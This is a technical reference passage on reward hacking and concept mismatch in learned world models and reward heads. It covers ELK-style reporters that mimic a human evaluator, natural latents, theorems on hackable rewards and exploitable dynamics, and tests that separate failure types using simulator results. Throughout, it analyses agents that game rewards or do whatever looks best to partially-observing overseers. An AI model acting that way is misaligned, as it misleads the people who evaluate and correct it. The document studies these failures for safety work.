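More labels do not rule out a reporter that interprets the predictor's state to suit the teacher. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A reporter could work out what the teacher would answer and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes that answer true. It would give the same answers as a human simulator, although it would count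 as a translator.

This argument is weaker than a theorem about training. Nobody has shown that gradient descent would find such a reporter, which would seem to waste computation by constructing an interpretation after working out the answer. But the argument does show that ordinary labels provide no correction from the predictor. A reporter is corrected only by its teacher, whereas a person learning a foreign language can be corrected by its speakers.

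One proposed remedy is for interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network compute, to supply the labels. They would answer questions about small parts of the predictor first and work up to questions about diamonds. They could also record when each new representation appears during the predictor's training. Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not cover this kind of feedback, which is based on the predictor's internals. The reporter would still copy any systematic mistakes the researchers made, and the method needs researchers who can already interpret large parts of the network.

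### Whether narrow data could ever be enough

Another attempt at an impossibility proof assumes an algorithm that takes correct labels for a limited set of easy cases and returns a reporter. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" to at least some cases outside the easy set. Users could add those cases to the training data and run the algorithm again. If they repeated this forever, the reporter would seem to approach a complete definition of the concept, including cases that depend on what people value, even though the original labels answered only plain factual questions. The proponents concluded that such an algorithm probably cannot exist, but conceded that they had no formal proof.

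Their example is a robot surgeon that operates on someone's dog and turns its body into a mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog's molecules now have the wrong handedness, so it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. The owner, who knows nothing about handedness in biology, would have called the dog healthy. Mirroring a diamond leaves it the same diamond for most purposes, and rotating a dog is harmless. A reporter seems to need some information about why people care about dogs and diamonds to tell which of these changes matter.

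Critics raised three objections to repeating the training. An algorithm that classifies documents could meet both guarantees by accepting, in each round, documents with one more blank space at the end. It would improve forever without learning anything of interest. Training on the reporter's own answers also adds no evidence, so if the final reporter is right, the original labels must already have contained enough information. Small errors would also build up. If each round has an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is only 37%.

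A simpler argument doesn't need the repetition. If two concepts fit all the labels but disagree about a new case, a reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" has to refuse that case. Its designers can safely let it say "yes" there only if they make an assumption that excludes one of the concepts. The proponents replied that the same reasoning would rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, which works well in practice. But the argument excludes only a guarantee, and classifiers of cats and dogs have none for unusual images.

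A reporter might also answer "ambiguous" in hard cases, and a planner could then choose plans with clear outcomes. This only helps if the reporter identifies the hard cases, and the owner would have thought the mirror-image dog was an easy one.

### When one model must contain another's concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. They infer that babies must do nearly all the work of finding possible referents before they hear the word. If there are only a few good candidates for a concept, a little data may be enough to choose between them. Wentworth and Lorell look for candidates that any accurate model must contain.

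They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables of their own, written Λ. The theorem needs two conditions. A latent variable mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

It is redundant if each observable is enough to determine it:

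Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. They prove that Alice's latent is a function of every such latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

For example, two cameras might watch a gripper from opposite sides, each producing a number from 1 to 4. Each camera independently shows 3 or 4 when the gripper holds a cup, and 1 or 2 when it is empty. Alice's latent is whether the gripper holds a cup. It mediates, because once she knows the answer, she learns nothing more about one camera's number from the other's. It is also redundant, because she can get the answer from either camera alone.

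Bob's model has no variable for holding a cup, but his latent always determines whether the gripper holds one. Suppose some value b of the latent left this open. Given b, the first camera might show 1 or 2, and the second might show 3 or 4. Bob's latent mediates, so the two readings are independent given b, and the first camera could show a low number while the second shows a high one. But a low number on one camera never occurs with a high number on the other, and Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so no such b exists. The general proof uses the same idea, that anything both observables reveal must be determined by whatever makes them independent.

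The proof in the other direction is shorter. Bob could use the first camera's reading, X₁, as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. So if Alice's latent is a function of each latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning it must also be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

Temperature is another natural latent. Distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed state of one part gives no information about another. This partly answers de Blanc's worry about an agent whose goal is a certain temperature. If the agent's new physics makes the same predictions about those parts of the gas, and the parts are independent given its new latent variables, then those variables must determine the temperature.

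Exact natural latents are rare because they require something that both observables always agree on, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which a small amount of uncertainty may remain. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches, and the median of a batch is nearly redundant, since the two medians differ about 2% of the time. The bias must therefore nearly determine the median.

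We can apply the theorem to a reward head by treating the latent state z as Bob's latent. If two parts of the observation each reveal whether the gripper holds the cup, and z mediates between them, then some function of z gives the right answer in every case the theorem covers, so the encoder must have kept the information. But LeWorldModel's training does not ensure that z mediates. If the encoder ignored cups, the two parts would be related in a way that z did not explain. The theorem also shows only that a suitable function exists. That function may be too complicated for a linear head, and the labels may fit a different function equally well.

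Redundancy creates a further difficulty when the observables are camera images. A natural latent over two images can always be determined from either image alone. If someone uses a fake that fools both cameras, the images no longer show whether the gripper holds a real cup, only whether it appears to. The theorem then guarantees a counterpart for the appearance, which is what a human simulator reports. Designers could choose observables closer to the physical facts, as in the gas example, but they would need reason to believe that the robot's model and their own agree about those observables.

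Some goals also depend on a relation between parts. Whether a lid fits a box, for example, may depend on the sizes of both. A commenter on *Natural latents: the concepts*, an online essay about the theory, asks how an account based on redundancy can handle information like this, which exists only in the combination.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises Wentworth and Lorell for returning to the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the interest in their theory comes from the hope that it will apply to human values. The essay proposes a wider set of test cases, including balls in general, one particular ball called Bluey, oranges, a particular dog, monogamy and consciousness. Readers suggested adding honesty, which may include a judgment that honest behaviour is good, and chairs, which have little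 in common except that one person can sit on them.

"Chair" is the closest of these to what engineers ask of robots. Examples of a concept like "successful grasp" or "tidy table" may share a purpose more than a physical structure, and no one has shown that such concepts are natural latents. The theorem is sound either way, but no one knows how many objectives it covers.

### Errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics

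Recent theory treats errors in the reward and the predictor together, based on whether an error can reverse the order of two policies. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1.

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions R and R′ hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

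J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

A learned reward R′ is exploitable if it favours a policy π′ over another policy π when π is better under the true reward R. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the matching definition for dynamics. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, T and T′, which give the probabilities of the next state after each action. They are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π), where J is the expected return under the model in the subscript.

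A learned reward can be hackable even when it ranks every individual action correctly. Suppose a robot makes one choice among three actions, with these rewards:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Always taking action 2 has a true value of 0.9 and a learned value of 0.5. Taking action 1 with probability 0.7 and action 3 otherwise has a value of 0.7 on both measures. The learned reward therefore ranks the mixture higher, even though its true value is lower. This reversal would be impossible if the robot could only choose a single action with certainty.

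Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. Any two reward functions are then hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. On a finite set of policies, there is always a different, non-trivial reward that is unhackable, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies and excludes. By definition, such a reward can rank two policies differently from the true reward only when one of the rewards treats them as equal and the other does not.

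The 2026 paper proves the corresponding result for dynamics. On a set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one assigns every policy the same value. The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two values rise and fall together there. Value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so this agreement extends to all policies.

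The result holds even if designers consider only policies close to optimal, or only nearly deterministic policies. For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no general guarantee that a different but unexploitable model exists. However, in its counterexample, every transition model ranks the three policies in the same order, so no model can be exploited.

These theorems cover worlds with finitely many states and actions, and a reversal may be too small to matter. The paper therefore calls two models ε-exploitable only if both differences in value exceed ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, it calculates a safe horizon,

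H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

where δ is the largest disagreement between the models about the probability of any set of next states. If 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks, is at most H, no reversal larger than ε is possible. The proof uses a known bound on how far the two models can differ about the value of any one policy. A reversal of more than ε in both directions needs a difference greater than ε for at least one of the two policies.

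For ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, an error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001. Errors in the reward accumulate more slowly because a mistaken reward, unlike a mistaken transition, does not affect later states. If a reward head is wrong by at most 0.01 in every state, a policy's value over 11 effective steps is wrong by at most 0.11.

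Neither calculation transfers easily to the robots described earlier. Engineers measure a head's average error on test data, but the bound requires its worst error in any state. The measure of model error is also very strict for LeWorldModel's predictor, which forecasts a single vector. If two deterministic models predict even slightly different next states, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε steps. The formula still explains why planners that look further ahead need much better predictors.

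*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every exploitable pair of transition models has a counterpart in reward hacking. Suppose faulty dynamics make an agent prefer π′ to the better policy π. A wrong reward can produce the same mistaken preference even when the agent has the true dynamics. If the reward for each state and action equals how much more often π′ visits it than π does, with later visits discounted, then π′ scores higher than π.

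The reverse does not hold. Suppose that at every step the true reward is higher for action 1 and the learned reward is higher for action 2. An agent that always takes action 2 then scores higher under the learned reward than one that always takes action 1. No error in the dynamics could produce this ranking under the true reward, because the rewards depend only on the actions, not on the states they lead to.

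When a robot chooses the worse of two plans, an engineer cannot tell from the choice alone whether the predictor or the reward head caused the error. Applying the head to the states the robot actually reaches, as Tian and colleagues did with their latent distance, can distinguish these causes.

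## Tests that separate a mismatch of concepts from an ordinary generalization error

When a robot hovers in front of a cup and collects the reward for holding it, the reward head may refer to the wrong thing or may only have failed to generalize. The two explanations imply different repairs, which an engineer can try.

The table sorts failures into five kinds on this basis. The scheme is this reference's own, built from the theory above.

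| Failure | What is wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The head is wrong, but another head on the same latent state would be right, and more correct labels would find it | Refit the head with correct labels from the states where it failed |
| Missing information | No function of the latent state recovers the referent | Look for any head on the same latent state that succeeds |
| Ambiguous pointer | Two heads fit every label the designers can give, and only one of them follows the referent | Change the referent while keeping the appearance the same |
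| Dynamics error | The head judges the predicted state correctly, but the real world does not reach that state | Execute the plan and compare the real states with the predicted ones |
| Undefined concept | The referent has no single counterpart in the agent's model, so labelling it correctly requires a decision about what people value | Ask whether people who know all the facts agree on the label |

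Parts of the scheme follow Christiano and colleagues' rules for counterexamples. They count a reporter's wrong answer as a failure only if the predictor understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the predictor knows that it is wrong. Their best evidence that the predictor knows is a case where it correctly forecasts the visible effects of an event while the reporter answers that the event did not happen. The rules exclude cases where information is missing, because the predictor does not know the answer, and cases where a concept is undefined, because no answer is unambiguously wrong.

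Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that the problem is several problems of different difficulty. The thesis sorts them mainly by how the agent's model changes. The model may become more or less detailed, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic physics, or the detail may stay the same while the context changes, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and an insult in another. Pärnpuu separately treats goals that turn out to have no object, such as finding a sister who does not exist. Using this division requires seeing what changed in the model, which is difficult when the model is a vector of 192 unlabelled numbers. The five tests in the table mostly require only the head's outputs, some labels and a record of what happened.

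### Dividing the error in two

Let h be the referent written as a number, for example 1 if the gripper holds the object and 0 if it does not. The best output that any head could give for a latent state z is

r*(z) = E[h | z],

the average of h over all the situations that the encoder turns into that z. The mean squared error of an actual head r then divides into two parts:

E[(r(z) − h)²] = E[(r(z) − r*(z))²] + E[Var(h | z)].

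This follows from writing r(z) − h as (r(z) − r*(z)) + (r*(z) − h) and expanding the square. For any given z, the first bracket is fixed and the second averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero and only the two squares remain.

A better head can reduce the term E[(r(z) − r*(z))²] to zero. The second term, E[Var(h | z)], measures how much the referent h still varies among situations with the same z. No head can reduce this term, because the information needed to tell those situations apart is missing from z.

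In an invented example, the gripper overlaps the object in the camera image in all 100 frames. It holds the object in 60 of them and hovers between the object and the camera in the other 40. A head that outputs 1 for every frame has an error of 1 on each of the 40 hovering frames and 0 on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.40.

Suppose first that the latent state contains no information about depth, and that all 100 frames give the same z. The best head outputs 0.6. Its error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which is 0.16 lower than before refitting. This reduction does little for the robot, because the refitted head still gives a real grasp and a hovering gripper the same reward, so the reward gives a planner no basis for choosing the grasp.

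If the latent state contains depth, r*(z) equals h in every frame, so the whole 0.40 error is removable. Designers who get correct labels, perhaps from a pressure sensor in the robot's fingers, can refit the head until the error is close to zero.

Now suppose the labels come from a person who sees only the same camera image and assumes every overlap is a grasp. This person labels all 100 frames as successes. The head still outputs 1, and its error stays at 0.40 however many labels the person adds. The latent state still contains the depth, so the error still counts as removable under the decomposition, but removing it would require labels that this person cannot give.

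The error term that a better head can remove therefore covers both estimation errors and ambiguous pointers. To tell them apart, let y be the label a person gives. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough head, training by squared error makes the head predict E[y | z]. Any difference left between E[y | z] and r*(z) comes from the labels, and more labels of the same kind will not reduce it. Strictly, a pointer is ambiguous only if both heads fit the labels, but a head that follows real grasps does not fit the 40 mistaken labels. If the designers discard every frame that the person cannot judge, both heads fit the rest. If they keep those frames, the wrong head fits the labels better. Both cases still belong under ambiguous pointers, because the labels follow appearance and cannot correct a head that does the same.

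### Measuring where the agent goes

The averages in the decomposition have to cover the states the optimized agent visits. Suppose the 100 overlapping frames come from a training set of 2,000, and the head scores the other 1,900 correctly because the gripper is nowhere near the object. The head's error over the whole set is only 0.02. But a planner that searches for high rewards will steer the robot into overlaps, where the error is 0.40. If hovering is easier than grasping, the robot may hover in 90 of every 100 overlaps, which raises the error to 0.90.

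The error from missing information also changes with the agent's behaviour. When the robot hovers 90% of the time, the best head without depth outputs 0.1, and the irreducible error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.24 when the robot hovered less. This term measures uncertainty, which is also low when the robot almost always fails, so a small value is not evidence that the robot does well.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the same effect for generative models trained on human preferences. It writes the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an output truly is, s is a feature that the preference data reward by accident, and α is between 0 and 1. Optimization multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization. In the paper's two-output example, optimization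 lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs, although the reward seemed predictive in training.

In the gripper example, a real grasp has q = 1 and s = 0, and a hovering gripper has q = 0 and s = 1. With α = 0.4, the formula gives them rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. If frames with no overlap get zero reward, the reward still predicts grasps well over all 2,000 frames. With λ = 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of hovering rather than grasping by e², about 7.4, so real grasps fall from 60% of overlaps to 17%.

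### Running the tests

An engineer should first compare what the reward indicated with what really happened. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which introduces a model that scores robot videos, uses this comparison to divide failures of learned rewards into two types. In reward hacking, the robot fails but the reward indicates success. In the other type, the reward correctly stays low but is too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Failures with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 were mainly reward hacking, while those with SOLE-R1 were more often due to weak signals. The comparison shows the direction of the error but not its cause. The paper also lists recurring mistakes, including misjudging objects whose state is unclear from an incomplete view, which suggests missing information, and giving credit for mere closeness or alignment, which could be an estimation error or an ambiguous pointer.

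To test for a dynamics error, the engineer executes the plan, encodes the frames that the camera really records, and applies the head to those latent states as well as to the predicted ones. If the head gives the predicted state a high score and the real one a low score, the predictor is at fault. If it also gives a high score to a real state in which the gripper is empty, the head is at fault. (Both may be.)

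A predictor's accuracy on recorded data is a poor substitute for this test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports experiments by Lambert and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The correlation between how well a model fitted the data and how much reward the robot earned was as low as 0.07. They could also alter a model so that it fitted the data equally well but the robot earned half as much reward. One reason is that errors build up over a plan. If each step enlarges the error by 10%, an error in the first prediction is more than ten times larger after 25 steps.

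The test for an undefined concept should come before any relabelling, because the other tests only work if a correct label exists. The people consulted need all the relevant facts, including those the camera does not show. Two people who disagree about a grasp may have seen it from different angles, in which case a second camera will resolve the disagreement. But if the cup is resting on top of the closed gripper, people can know exactly where it is and still disagree about whether the robot is holding it. The designers then have to decide what they want, which may depend on whether the robot is supposed to carry the cup or pour from it.

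Agreement among people proves little if they lack the facts, since the owner of the mirror-image dog would have called it healthy without hesitation. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which the designers can detect by asking the same people again.

### Looking for a head that works

An engineer can test for missing information by training heads of increasing size on the same latent states, with correct labels, and checking them on failing states held out from training. The check needs held-out states because a large head trained on few examples may memorize them. If any head succeeds on the held-out states, the information is there. If every head fails, the information may be missing, but a head the engineer didn't try might still succeed.

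A linear head alone is a weak test of whether a latent state contains a piece of information. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) divides its bound on mistaken rankings of actions into two terms. One comes from inaccurate estimates of what each action changes. The other, which the paper calls representation error, remains even if those estimates are perfect, because no weighted sum of the model's features equals the reward. Adding features can reduce representation error but makes the estimates harder to learn. A linear head also computes a weighted sum, so it can fail on a latent state that encodes depth nonlinearly, where a network with several layers would succeed. Failure suggests that the information is missing only if flexible heads fail too.

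If the information is missing from the latent state, the engineer can next train a similar network directly on the camera frames. If that network succeeds where the one trained on the latent state failed, the encoder discarded the information. If the frames also lack the information, another sensor may supply it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 systems that judge robot behaviour from video. For all five systems that accept several cameras through separate inputs, a poor main view together with two other cameras gave better judgments than a good main view alone, so the extra cameras recovered information missing from the main view.

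Liang and colleagues found that none of the interfaces they tested could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. Most of the systems still reported progress when given pairs of frames in which nothing relevant to the task was visible, so a confident score does not show that a system had evidence for it.

### Changing the referent and keeping the appearance

A reward head can't respond to a change in the referent if every sensor reading stays the same, because the latent state stays the same too. A test for an ambiguous pointer must therefore change the referent without changing the appearance that the labeller judges by, and the change must affect some other input to the encoder. In the gripper example, the labeller sees a video and the encoder also receives depth. The engineer stages pairs of scenes that look alike on video, with a real grasp in one and a hovering gripper in the other.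 A head that gives both scenes the same high reward is following the appearance.

Ordinary test sets contain few cases in which the usual signs of success don't match actual success. A common check on a measure of task progress is whether it rises through a video of a successful attempt. Liang and colleagues found that a control using only elapsed time got a perfect score on this check, higher than every learned system. They therefore collected real robot executions in which the signs and the outcome differ. In one set, the robot makes the right motion, but it doesn't have the intended effect. In another, it puts the object in the wrong place. In a third, it achieves the goal and then loses it, for example by knocking over a shelf it has just filled. In a fourth, the view needed to judge success is hidden.

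A head may fail on such pairs only because its training set contained too few of them, which is an estimation error. To check, the designers should add more of these pairs, labelled in their usual way, and refit. The new labels will correct the head if the usual labellers can tell the scenes apart, but otherwise they leave the pointer ambiguous.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove what happens in that case when people compare stretches of behaviour that they see only in part. Let G(s) be the true total reward of a sequence of states s, let o(s) be what the person observes of it, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability that the person gives to each sequence s′ after observing o. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training recovers

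G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′),

summed over s′, up to an added constant. This is the reward that the person expects from what is visible. An agent that maximizes it will do whatever looks best, and people have in fact misread the movements of a simulated robot hand during such training. The proof assumes that people make their choices by comparing expected rewards, with some randomness, and Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic.

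The designers might try to correct for what the person cannot see. Lang and colleagues show that even exact knowledge of the person's beliefs may not be enough. Suppose the person knows that 60% of overlaps are real grasps. The comparisons then reveal only the average value of an overlap,

0.6 × R(grasp) + 0.4 × R(hover) = 0.6,

relative to a frame with no overlap, which is worth zero. Rewards of 1 for a grasp and 0 for hovering satisfy this equation, but so do 0 for a grasp and 1.5 for hovering. No further comparison of this kind can decide between them. In other cases, constraints from the rest of the task leave only one solution. Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four small software-installation problems where ordinary training had led to a bad policy. It produced the best policy in three, one of them by luck, since the feedback had left the reward ambiguous.

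Retraining can also expose an ambiguous pointer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and compared them on specially designed tests. The networks' results diverged in every application the researchers studied, including medical imaging and language processing.

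D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which a network predicts the training data better by using the wrong feature. For example, doctors may draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. The marks help a network predict which lesions are cancerous, so every retrained network should learn to use them.

An engineer could train ten reward heads on the same labels with different seeds. If their rewards match on ordinary frames but differ on frames with hovering grippers, the labels fit more than one reward function. If all ten reward hovering, the result is harder to interpret, because the labellers may have made the same mistake every time, the latent state may not encode depth, or gradient descent may always lead to the same wrong readout.

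### Which failures are mismatches of concepts

An undefined concept is a mismatch of ontologies in the full sense, because the designers' category corresponds to no single thing in the agent's model. A concept that the encoder discarded is also a mismatch, because the designers distinguish held cups from unheld ones and the agent's model does not, even when the camera frames show the difference.

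A sensor's blind spot differs from a mismatch of concepts in that the agent may have the right concept but lack evidence. A person in a dark room has the concept of a cup but cannot see whether there is one on the table. Likewise, an agent may represent grasps well but be unable to identify one in a particular frame. The distinction is less clear if no sensor ever showed depth during training, because the blind spot then causes a mismatch. The agent could not have learned to represent depth, so a second camera would help only after retraining.

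Estimation errors and dynamics errors are not mismatches of concepts, because the agent's model contains what the designers care about and either the reward head or the forecast is inaccurate.

Pointers can be ambiguous even without a mismatch, since Friedl and colleagues derived their impossibility result for an agent that uses the same variables as its developers. But a mismatch probably makes training more likely to produce the wrong readout, because it makes complexity penalties less effective. Christiano and colleagues found that the direct translator, unlike the human simulator, gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones, for example from rigid bodies to molecules to atoms.

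This argument is about what could happen, and the size of the effect in trained networks has to be measured. An engineer can estimate it by training heads on the same latent state to predict either the real grasp or the appearance of a grasp, then comparing how large a head and how many correct labels each target requires. If a linear head can recover the appearance but only a deep network can recover the real grasp, the appearance has an advantage.

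### Whether the distinction is real

Christiano and colleagues saw two main difficulties in getting a model to report what it knows: ontology identification, and the possibility that the model contains a learned process with aims of its own. They did not think anyone could separate the two precisely, calling them "more like genres of counterexamples", and they were sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other. They were not discussing mismatch and generalization error, but the same caution applies. If recovering the grasp takes a billion-parameter head and ten million labels, the information is present but practically out of reach. Whether that counts as an estimation error depends on how much computing power and labelled data the designers can obtain.

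Underspecification describes ambiguous pointers well, but it does not cover all these failures. When information is missing, there is no correct head for training to overlook, and in dynamics errors the head is already right. D'Amour and colleagues also keep structural failures separate from underspecification. The ontology account also predicts, as underspecification alone does not, that training should select the wrong readout more often as the agent's concepts get further from human ones.

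Model splintering also connects concept mismatch with generalization error. A model here consists of features, the environments in which it is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A reward splinters when there are several natural ways to extend it to a more detailed model and they conflict. In the usual example, a robot is rewarded for finding red objects in a factory where every red object is a smooth cube and every blue one is a furry egg. Once the robot's model includes texture, the reward could extend to redness or to smoothness, and a red, furry cube would be rewarded only in the first case. Proponents see the same pattern in moral concepts such as honour and in classifiers given unfamiliar images.

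One critic objected that this conflates a change in the world with a change in the model. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may learn to classify by colour. It will then fail on a white cat, even though the classifier's features have not changed. The critic thought the difference matters for prevention, because designers can guard against unfamiliar scenes by controlling the environment or detecting novelty, and against a changing model by restricting how it changes. The critic agreed that the remedies are much the same once the failure has happened. The hovering gripper resembles the white cat, since nothing in the robot's model has changed. The proponents also distinguish preferences that people have not fully expressed, where more feedback helps, from preferences that are themselves unsettled, where more feedback is not enough. This distinction matches the test for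 undefined concepts.

Another argument attributes the problem to search. In many designs, one part of the system proposes plans and another grades them. Searching for the plan with the highest grade then also means searching for the grader's mistakes. A parable compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about her opinion of how hard he works. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds ways to impress her without working. Proponents point out that the difficulty seems just as great for simple goals, such as planting flowers, as for complicated ones. If so, an unclear concept is not the main cause, and a better grader is not the remedy. They would rather train an agent to care about flowers directly.

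Critics replied that such an agent is also dangerous if training gives it slightly wrong values, and that a fair comparison has to include that risk. The argument does apply to LeWorldModel's planner, which picks the candidate with the best score. It applies less directly to Dreamer 4, whose policy learned from scored futures but does not search for high scores when it acts.

Search determines which errors an agent encounters, so it can make a rare error common without changing what kind of error it is. In the invented example, a robot that picks at random among plans that end in an overlap would still hover 40% of the time. An engineer can measure how much search contributes by reducing the number of candidates or rounds and watching the failure rate. In Tian and colleagues' Wall task, stopping the search early helped, even though the underlying fault was a dynamics error.

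## Simulator experiments in which the true state is known

A simulator records exactly where every object is, so experimenters can check without a camera or anyone's judgment whether an agent reached its goal. They can compare the agent's actual success with the success its model predicted. They can also apply the learned reward to the frame the agent actually reached, to test for a dynamics error.

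### Plans that get worse as the search goes on

Tian and colleagues ran these checks on three published world models of the same type, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel (also called LeWM) and JEPA-WM. DINO-WM forecasts the features of DINOv2, an image encoder that stays fixed while the predictor trains. In the TwoRoom task, as in Wall, the agent must go through a door, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. The predicted cost of a plan is the latent distance between the forecast and the goal picture, so it is an embedding reward with the sign reversed.

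With DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, the cross-entropy planner's success rate fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30, even as the predicted cost kept falling. The declines were smaller with LeWM, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but the agent misses the goal when it carries out the plan. The term comes from images altered so that a classifier confidently gives the wrong label. They defined a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that its final plan failed, out of those that its plan solved after at least one round. They also tested a second planner, MPPI, which keeps all its candidates but gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

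| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
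| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Push-T | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The theorems in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* imply that some reversals of this kind are nearly unavoidable, but they don't establish how often a planner will encounter them. In these tests, the frequency depended heavily on the task. DINO-WM lost more than half of its solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T or PointMaze.

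Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem because they let the agent replan after carrying out its first plan. The standard test on Wall also stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start getting worse. Under those rules, the agent had solved 88% of the tasks by the end of its second plan.

### Failures that the model cannot detect

Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores that might identify bad plans before the agent carries them out. They measured how often each score rated a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

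The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with a successful earlier one in 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time.

Scores that measure how unfamiliar the predicted states are did little better. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example got 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of the other scores of this kind got 0.56 and 0.63. This is to be expected, because the goal picture is an ordinary frame, and a planner that searches for predicted states close to it will find ones that look ordinary.

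The planned actions gave slightly more information. On Wall, many failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data, and scores based on this reached 0.61 and 0.63. Limiting actions to the training range reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. But on Cube, only 3% of actions were outside the range, and the same limit left the rate at 16%. Most of the failing Cube plans therefore combine ordinary actions in a sequence that the model predicts wrongly.

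### Checking a forecast against its actions

Tian and colleagues then reduced the failures without changing the world model or the embedding reward. They trained a small network on recorded frames to infer the action that leads from one latent state to the next. Given a plan's predicted states, the network estimates which actions would normally produce them. If these estimates differ from the planned actions, the predicted states are probably wrong. They call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

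The three models predict one latent state for each block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state. For example, an agent that takes five equal steps to the right can end up in the same place as one that takes a few longer steps and then waits. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, such a network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while one that estimated each action separately did no better than guessing the average.

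Let c(a) be the predicted cost of a plan a, and let r(a) be the average squared difference between the planned sums and the inferred ones. The planner now minimises c(a) + λ r(a), where λ sets the strength of the check. It prefers a good plan to a bad one if

λ [r(bad) − r(good)] > c(good) − c(bad).

Suppose the bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.10 and the good plan 0.12, so the original planner picks the bad one. If r is 0.5 for the bad plan and 0.1 for the good one, any λ above 0.05 makes the planner pick the good plan instead. The check can therefore help even if it doesn't reliably identify bad plans, as long as r tends to be higher for them.

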